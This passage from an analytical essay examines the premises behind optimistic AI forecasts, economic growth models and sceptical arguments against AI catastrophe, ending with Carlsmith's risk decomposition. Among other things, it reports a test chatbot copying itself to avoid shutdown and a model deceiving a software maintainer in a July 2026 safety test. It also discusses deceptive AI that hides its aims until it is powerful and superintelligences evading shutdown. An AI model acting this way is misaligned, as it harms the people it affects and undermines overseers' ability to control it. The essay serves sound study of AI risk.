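| AI systems stay under control | Sets it aside | Assumes it, but lists it as the first task |
| Intelligence is the scarce input | Argues for it, mainly in biology | Asserts it, together with energy |
| Discoveries pass quickly into use | Argues for it in medicine | Assumes it |
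| Greater output reaches most people | Argues for it in part, and calls it a goal | Calls it a goal |
| People agree on what a good outcome is | Argues for it briefly | Leaves it open |

Amodei's conclusion is conditional, so he doesn't have to show that the systems will stay under control. He discusses the dangers in a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeats his definition of powerful AI. Dividing the subject this way is fair, but anyone who quotes the medical forecast without its condition adds a premise that Amodei didn't defend.

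Altman predicts the good outcome outright, then puts solving alignment first on a list of things to do. In a reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is reassuring people when the default outcome is not fine. Mowshowitz is taking a side in the dispute over alignment failure, but Altman offers no argument on that point.

### Whether intelligence is the scarce input

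Amodei states more clearly than most advocates what could make his forecast fail. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists can't choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow people down, and an aligned AI would respect them. Finally, AI can't break physical laws. He expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first, but thinks it will find ways around many of them later.

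He gives three reasons for thinking that talent is nonetheless the main shortage in biology. First, the same few researchers often make several of the big discoveries. Second, many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Third, successful projects are often small and neglected, which suggests that a lack of money isn't the main obstacle.

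The evidence behind each reason has another possible explanation. A researcher with one success gets more funding and better students, which help produce the next. The CRISPR example relies on hindsight, since nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that led nowhere. Amodei calls his tenfold figure a guess.

The forecast also depends on whether major discoveries must wait for slower work. Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while everything else continues at its current pace. If the two halves add up, ten years would bring 55 years' worth of progress, which is within Amodei's range. If each discovery must instead wait for slower work that now takes half the total time, the bottleneck calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.8, and ten years would bring 18 years' worth. Amodei argues that most discoveries are independent and that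 the rest of medicine mostly follows from them, and his forecast depends heavily on the second claim.

The strongest support for this step in 2026 came from mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

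Altman had predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and he was right. But mathematics lacks most of the obstacles on Amodei's list, because a proof doesn't require cells, patients or permits. The result shows how fast AI can make progress where thinking is almost the only input, but not how fast it can make progress in a hospital. Even in mathematics, people still have to work out why the proof succeeds before they can use its ideas elsewhere, because Alpöge published no conventional paper.

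### From discovery to use

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect a small benefit. He contrasts these drugs with the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked well and which regulators approved in nine months. Statistics partly support his argument, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

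However, a trial with fewer patients still has to wait for a slow disease to progress. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was infecting so many people that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. Trials of a drug against ageing would not have that advantage. Amodei concedes in a footnote that if AI doubled the human lifespan within his five to ten years, people might not know it by then.

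No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, and the FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is contested, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Other candidates have failed, one in phase 1 trials and another in phase 2.

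According to the tracker, about 70% of drugs also pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so only 6–7% pass all three. If every candidate from an AI succeeded, the same number of trials would therefore produce about fifteen times as many approved drugs. But by the tracker's figures the three phases usually take roughly two to seven years in total, and a higher success rate doesn't shorten them.

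These results show that the fourth premise of Amodei's argument is separate from the third. They don't refute him, since the drugs now in late trials came from much weaker AI than he describes. Altman doesn't discuss the delay. He observes that people quickly get used to new wonders, but his examples are mostly software, which doesn't need trials or factories to reach hundreds of millions of users.

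### The case for explosive growth

Economists have put the argument for abundance into equations. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as annual world output at least 30% above its previous peak, about ten times the normal growth rate. Their three arguments for it all assume that AI can replace human workers across most of the economy.

One concerns increasing returns. Today, a richer economy can buy more machines, but it can't buy more people. If AI can do people's work, output can be reinvested in every input, including labour. Growth then accelerates if

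r + d > 1

where r is the returns to research for the whole economy and d is the percentage by which output rises when all physical inputs rise by 1%. An estimate for the United States puts r at about 0.32, so d has to exceed only 0.68. A software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs r above 1 because nothing else in that loop grows. Here the extra output also pays for more machines and more AI workers. Land and energy could still hold d down, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth has room for about a hundredfold expansion of both.

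Another argument assumes cheap digital workers but no other new technology. If the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, hardware that matches it cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and growth exceeds 30% a year if society saves at least a fifth of its income. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as a high-end estimate, the hardware costs $150,000, and society would have to save all its income to grow that fast. They expect falling hardware prices to close such a gap. At their rate of one halving every two and a half years, a tenfold drop would take a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out robots and assumes someone has written software as efficient as the brain.

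The last argument is that rapid automation would cause a one-time jump in output. They calculate that output could rise a hundredfold if AI took over 90% of tasks. Growth would average at least 30% a year only if that rise happened within about 18 years. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

### The weak-link reply

Several economists think an economy is limited by its weakest parts. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that growth depends less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He accepts that AI may eventually do every task a human can, but argues that growth will accelerate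 slowly until then.

The disagreement is over the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make total output unlimited, but when it is below 1, every task is essential.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantity. If f is the share of the economy that AI can't do, output is multiplied by

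(1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula but with an exponent of 1/(1 − σ), because they let workers and machines freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. The table shows both.

| Share automated | σ | Output if freed inputs don't move | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
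| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 90% | 0.7 | 215 times | 2,150 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so in their model automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, raises output by less than a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.5 to get their hundredfold gain. They consider values below about a third probably implausible, including the 0.3 on which Jones and Tonetti base their case.

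Both sides take their values for σ from studies of how easily machines replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for σ because they include the effect of switching whole tasks from people to machines. They add that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since around 2000, while computing power grew enormously. The falling share is good evidence that σ is below 1, but a σ of 0.7 could also produce it.

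The assumption about whether inputs move between tasks is less visible, but at 90% automation it matters more than the choice between 0.3 and 0.5. Jones and Tonetti keep inputs fixed only in this simple example, and their full model concentrates labour on the remaining tasks. Their examples of those tasks include rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. A redundant programmer could learn to do either, but it would take more than a month.

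σ explains much of the divide but not all of it, because growth in the full model also depends on the speed of automation. With the same σ, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns, but approaches 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the faster scenario, incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, chiefly because its author thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

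Difficulties with control could also create weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people have to supervise AI so closely that a quarter of tasks stay unautomated. With σ at a third, their formula gives an eightfold rise in output, or about 11% a year if the rise takes twenty years. That growth would be extraordinary by past standards but not explosive. In the working-paper version of his essay, Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the risks forward, because someone who damages a single essential link, such as the financial system, can harm everything that depends on it.

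### Who receives the output

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI eventually does every task, growth explodes and capital owners' share of income rises to 100%. If a few tasks always need people, that share falls to zero and income goes to workers instead, but growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year. Explosive growth would therefore not reach most people through wages. To benefit, they would have to own some capital or receive part of the income from those who do.

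Amodei expects people to keep earning for a while, because AI that does 90% of a job makes the other 10% more valuable. In the long run, he thinks the present economic system will stop making sense, and he suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. For poor countries, he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth, which he says won't happen by default. At that rate, an average income of $2,000 becomes about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, so sub-Saharan Africa would need the whole decade to match present-day China, as he hopes it will. He is more confident about medicine, guessing that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in five to ten years. The precedents he cites, such as the eradication of smallpox, show that this is possible.

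Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but says the world will be getting richer so fast that people can consider policies they never could before. That growth would make sharing affordable, but the people who own the AI and the governments that could tax them might not choose to share.

American workers' share of income in private business fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. The fall fits the worry about distribution, but it came before modern AI was in wide use. Pay can also rise while workers' share falls. If their share fell from 58% to 57.5% in a year while output per hour rose by 2%, pay per hour would still rise by a little over 1%.

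### What counts as a good outcome

Amodei calls his vision both radical and "blindingly obvious", and argues that simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy lead most people towards it. Few would dispute that curing children's diseases is good. But he also wants a coalition of democracies to gain a decisive lead in AI and set the terms for everyone else, and he expects people to control their own biology, including reproduction. Many people who support the cures would reject one or both of these ideas. He acknowledges that not everyone will share his values, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

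In Altman's essay, this step is hidden inside the word "alignment". He defines solving alignment as getting AI to pursue what "we collectively really want over the long-term". He then says society should soon start discussing how to define collective alignment. By his definition, engineers can't solve alignment, the first task on his list, until people have settled what they collectively want, or at least how to decide it. Defining alignment more narrowly, as AI doing what its operators intend, would avoid this problem, but then the good outcome would depend on who the operators were.

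### Testing a young forecast

A year of ordinary growth in output per hour refutes the abundance argument only if the argument implied a different growth rate for that year.

Amodei's five to ten years begin when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. Current models meet part of his definition, since they prove theorems that people had tried and failed to prove. But the definition also requires days or weeks of independent work, and in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted alone. On that reading, the five to ten years haven't begun. A forecaster could keep making this excuse indefinitely, so it helps that Amodei wrote down his definition.

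The weak-link model doesn't predict a visible boom yet either. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.3, an unlimited supply of it would give output a one-time increase of about 0.9%, which could be hard to notice in the national statistics. Both sides should therefore expect roughly ordinary growth for now, and seeing it should barely change anyone's view of who is right. It would be evidence only against the claim that a boom is already under way. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, growth starts at 4.2% a year and exceeds 6% by 2030. Several years near 2%, which Jones gives as the US rate for the past 150 years, would make that scenario hard to defend.

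Drugs designed with the AI of 2026 will mostly finish their clinical trials between about 2028 and 2033 if the phases take as long as usual. If they finish sooner, that would support Amodei's claim that better drugs need less testing. He also predicts ten major biological discoveries a year instead of one. That increase should be visible before the trial results, because discoveries don't need clinical trials. But biologists may need years to recognise which discoveries were major, as they did with CRISPR.

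## Arguments that AI will not cause a catastrophe

People who expect no catastrophe also rely on steps they seldom write down. The claim that scaling has hit a wall, for example, assumes that developers' methods will not change. Many of these arguments come from newspapers, blogs and interviews, where people aren't expected to list their premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) supplies premises for three of the most popular arguments, without claiming that any particular critic accepts them all. It concludes that none of the three gives a compelling reason to dismiss the risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper's conclusions deserve the same scrutiny as the arguments.

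### Concern about extinction as a distraction

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among others, have complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased systems, misinformation and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues' version has two premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, shifts companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
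2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that concern about AI catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. California's governor signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. The second premise depends on a hidden step, that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. Swoboda and colleagues grant that this is sometimes true, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

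The best defence of this step is that governments can pass only so many laws. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing requirements, which they blame on its weak capacity to make policy. A government that does so little may well have to choose between problems, but this doesn't show that talk of extinction displaced anything.

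Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about public debate, not about AI. Talk of extinction could be both distracting and true. Concluding that AI will not cause a catastrophe would require the further premise that a danger is unreal if discussing it has bad effects, and that premise is plainly false.

### Human weakness as the real danger

Other critics say that the danger lies in people, who may use AI recklessly, believe the hype about it or turn it into a weapon. In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

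1. AI threatens humanity's existence only in combination with human failings.
2. If so, people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. People have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. If people can reduce the threat in this way and have other reasons to do so, they have little need to spend much on studying AI takeover.

Another argument holds that AI would cause a catastrophe only through human failings, and that people can overcome those failings well enough, so there is little need to spend money on preventing one. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Against the first, several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender can call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but by that reasoning every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the premise is almost trivial.

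The hidden step is the fourth premise's assumption that people can tell which failings matter without studying how an AI might take over. In its defence, many precautions work whatever the source of the threat. Better computer security, for instance, stops both human and AI intruders.

During the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project. The attack supports the first premise and counts against the fourth. The testers' decision to loosen the safeguards helped make the attack possible, but researchers only learned how dangerous that decision was by studying the model afterwards.

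### Chances to intervene

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen, until somebody had automated the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into one argument:

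1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons and failing to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion of these arguments is that people can prevent the catastrophe. Predicting safety from this is the optimistic version of inferring "will" from "could", because it also assumes, without stating it, that people will recognise a checkpoint and act on it.

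Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are nearly useless, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into weapons systems and store copies of itself. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) had similarly criticised people who propose simply switching it off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". This reply depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. A system that surpasses people at nearly everything would presumably surpass them at avoiding shutdown, but one that was brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at deception might not.

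They see more promise in the checkpoint that comes before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities are hard to predict, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

The best defence of the hidden step is that people need to succeed only once. If they had an independent 50% chance of acting at each of five checkpoints, they would have a 97% chance of acting at least once. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because the competition that leads people to ignore one checkpoint would probably lead them to ignore the next.

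OpenAI's restriction on Astra in August 2026 shows that a company can quickly cut back its use of a valuable system. But other models took up most of the freed compute, so research carried on elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, which limits how much delay one company's restraint can cause.

### No drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that people wrongly attribute their own motives to machines. He and Anthony Zador made the case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

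1. People want to dominate because evolution made them social animals with an appetite for status.
2. AI did not evolve in this way.
3. AI will therefore want to dominate only if people build that desire into it, and they won't.

LeCun repeated the argument in February 2026, saying that machines will desire domination only "if we hardwire it into them" (ThePrint, *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). Pinker had made a similar point in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), where he accused pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

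The hidden step is the assumption that an AI would seek control only if it wanted control for its own sake. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI could also seek control because it helps achieve some quite different goal. The word "hardwire" also implies that developers write an AI's goals into it, when they actually train a system and then try to find out what it does. *The Selfish Machine* considers whether the argument could also fail because selection among AI systems might produce selfish drives without any biological evolution.

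LeCun's best defence is that the argument from instrumental convergence shows that power is useful, but not that a trained system would seek decisive power over humanity. He may be right that AI won't try to dominate, but its lack of an evolved drive to do so isn't enough to show that.

Some of the evidence that chatbots want to survive is weaker than it sounds. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) examines a test that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had summarised as showing that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying that it was being shut down because the company had abandoned that aim, and explaining how it could copy itself to another server. A chatbot that copies itself under those conditions may just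 be following instructions. When Quanta's journalist asked about a survival instinct, Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would see that it needed to survive. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't require AI to want survival as people do.

Mythos 5's attack is better evidence because it shows that an AI can behave harmfully without a specific drive to do so. Nobody had built in a desire to deceive a software maintainer. But the model was probably pursuing a limited goal, so the attack doesn't show that AI will seek domination.

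LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive, though not through language models, so he can't rely on a technical barrier to rule it out. He says the systems his new company is developing will be more powerful and easier to control.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large changes. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that people may be unable to control.

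One argument is that adoption is slow. A new ability changes little until companies build products around it and organisations rearrange their work. Electricity brought factories few productivity gains for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

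The other claim is that people can stay in control of AI as it becomes more capable, even without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect capability to grow indefinitely, but think people can limit AI's power. Operators can restrict a system to the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold. Businesses would have a reason to do this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them instead, its owners would shut it down long before giving it control of a factory.

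Slow adoption matters less to the risk of catastrophe than it first appears. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. Derek Thompson, the journalist they were replying to, accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI's risks are abnormal. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that control can be enough without alignment.

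The claim about control depends on the hidden assumption that good behaviour in minor tasks predicts good behaviour in important ones. But a deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. Their best defence is that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help them detect deception, so advances in AI help with detecting deception as well as with carrying it out.

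Recent evidence on this step is mixed. The July incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because restricting internet access would have prevented an attack on a real project. But the testers, who were experts at a government safety body, had deliberately chosen the looser conditions. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in simulations of the incident, but if that was because they suspected a test, their record in minor tasks is a poor guide to what they would do with real power.

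Narayanan and Kapoor make some testable predictions. They expect AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But they describe only what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities and leave out military AI. Someone could agree with the whole essay and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, because a median is a poor guide to the risk of unlikely disasters.

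### Too speculative to act on

Many sceptics say the danger is too speculative to guide policy. Bareis and colleagues' phrase "wishful worries" is one version of this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor define a risk as speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The chance of nuclear war is different because it depends largely on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid.

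The claim that such a risk is not worth acting on rests on a hidden assumption that people can wait to find out how large it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%, which makes the overall risk 2%. A precaution would remove the risk but would be as bad as a 3% chance of catastrophe, so it isn't worth taking now. If research could settle the question in time, people would need the precaution in only one case out of ten, which on average would be as bad as a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. Research would then be worth as much as a reduction in risk of up to 1.7 percentage points, the difference between 2% and 0.3%. If research couldn't settle the question in time, this 2% risk would matter as much as any other 2% risk.

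A speculative risk can justify urgent research, and sometimes a delay in costly measures, but it can't justify inaction. The AI Futures Project rejects treating speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category.

The best defence is that restricting AI would be very difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They prefer measures that help whether or not the danger comes from AI, such as better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. This is a good reason to prefer precautions that are easier to take, but those would be enough only if the more extreme dangers were unlikely.

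Some questions about misalignment are becoming less speculative. For example, the simulations based on the July incident measured how often each model would attack an outsider. These results are about existing models, and it is less clear what they imply about much more capable ones.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and they identify four main ways this could happen.

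| Survival story | What has to happen | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity | AI may improve itself, and millions of human-level systems could be dangerous without superintelligence |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | People disagree about the danger, the benefits are tempting, and developers are in a race |
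| Alignment | Powerful AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity | AI may compete with people for resources and control, and companies will keep building systems that serve some people against others |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Every safeguard depends on something fallible, and new abilities may outrun the safeguards |

The sceptical arguments differ in which of the stories they rely on. LeCun relies on alignment, because he expects AI to have harmless goals, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on oversight. The argument from checkpoints combines a ban with oversight. The complaints about distraction and speculation contain no explanation of how humanity would survive.

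Cappelen and colleagues think an accident may be the most likely trigger for a ban. It would have to be large enough to alarm people, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fixable fault. The July incident would be a weak trigger by this standard, because it did no real-world harm and newer models mostly avoided the behaviour. Cappelen and colleagues also raise the possibility that preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely and so leave people exposed to a larger accident.

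Alignment in their sense requires only that AI be indifferent to humanity, not morally admirable. But this indifference might not last, because if powerful systems left the Earth to explore space, companies would resume work on systems they could use.

The case against oversight depends heavily on considering a period of a few thousand years. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 3% over thirty years, but to about 95% over three thousand. The long period also makes it easier to dismiss obstacles to AI progress that might last only decades. A reader who cares mainly about this century can accept much of the reasoning and still be more optimistic.

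They estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Their examples show how much the result varies.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
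| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Destruction" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

The paper contains two numerical errors. It says that if each story has a chance of between 5% and 25%, the probability of destruction is between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. It also says that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction. Their probabilities of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about three.

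Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, say at least 5%, and that ruling out a significant risk would take unreasonable confidence. Their formula gives limited support to this conclusion. If each story has a 53% chance, the probability of destruction is below 5%, and if each has a 69% chance, it is below 1%. These chances are harder to justify than they look, because each assumes that the earlier stories have failed. Oversight, for example, has to work on powerful AI that is already misaligned. Still, the 5% comes from their judgment about how serious the difficulties are, and the formula only combines such judgments.

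### Who bears the burden of proof

Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". But the survival stories are largely denials of premises in the case for catastrophe. Saying that a technical barrier will stop AI, for instance, amounts to denying that AI will become extremely powerful. The probability of a catastrophe doesn't depend on which side has the burden of proof. Asking for survival stories is useful because it makes sceptics state their assumptions, but it doesn't make those assumptions less likely to be true.

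Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they find a gap in an argument for catastrophe and conclude that a catastrophe is improbable. If the argument raised someone's estimate from 1% to 20%, refuting it should return the estimate to about 1%. Someone who already thought the probability was 10% for other reasons should return to 10%. To conclude that a catastrophe is improbable, a sceptic needs a separate premise that the probability was low before the argument was considered.

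The usual support for that premise is that no technology has yet ended humanity. Such a short record can't establish a very low probability by itself. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n successes and no failures, the chance that the next case fails is 1/(n + 2). After twenty transformative technologies without an extinction, this would be 1/22, or about 4.5%. The rule initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, which is probably too pessimistic here, but a much lower estimate needs some other justification. The record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to record a technology that caused extinction.

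The default probability of catastrophe also depends on what AI is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity, which suggests a low probability, while people who use the gorilla argument compare it with the arrival of a more capable species. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, tend to give low estimates, perhaps because they start from comparisons like the one with electricity. Much of the dispute is over which comparison is right, and finding a gap in an argument for catastrophe doesn't settle that.

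If a catastrophe were likely, someone could probably give a good argument that it would happen, so repeated failures by able people to do so should lower its probability somewhat. They shouldn't lower it very far, since people have often failed to foresee disasters. Similarly, Swoboda and colleagues' criticisms show that three arguments for dismissing the danger are weak, but they don't show that the danger is great.

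A burden of proof is better understood as a rule for making decisions when the evidence is inconclusive. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification from those who would restrict AI companies before any harm has occurred, because restrictions limit people's freedom and deprive them of the technology's benefits. Someone deciding whether to release a system that nobody could recall might reasonably require its developer to show that it is safe. Both rules can be sensible because they apply to different decisions and guard against different mistakes.

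## Putting probabilities on the steps

A rule about the burden of proof can settle a decision without anyone estimating the danger, but people who want to compare the risk from AI with other risks need an estimate. Many of them get one by probabilistic decomposition, splitting a forecast into steps and giving each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Writing a number beside every step makes it harder to overlook a weak one. But the method has its own hidden assumptions about how the steps depend on each other and whether the outcome requires all of them.

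### The chain rule

The method relies on the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain on the day of a match, with a 60% chance that the organisers cancel if it rains and a 3% chance if it stays dry. The chance that it rains and they cancel is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. The overall chance that they cancel is about 20%. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.2 instead of 0.6 would give 6%, a third of the right answer.

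The rule is a theorem that holds for any number of steps, so a staged forecast can be wrong only if some of its probabilities are wrong or the outcome can happen without all the steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of AI risk comes from Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and can predict how having power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

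1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
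6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He gives a reason for most of the numbers. He puts incentives at 80% rather than higher because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any single system that plans. He puts trillion-dollar failures at 65% because he expects smaller accidents to come first, and people may respond to them. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he sees a large gap between damage on that scale and the loss of all human power.

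Carlsmith treats the product as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that almost any such catastrophe would involve the last three premises, and he thought that scenarios in which one of the others is false make up no more than about half the risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10% rather than 5%, so adding a point or two may be too little.

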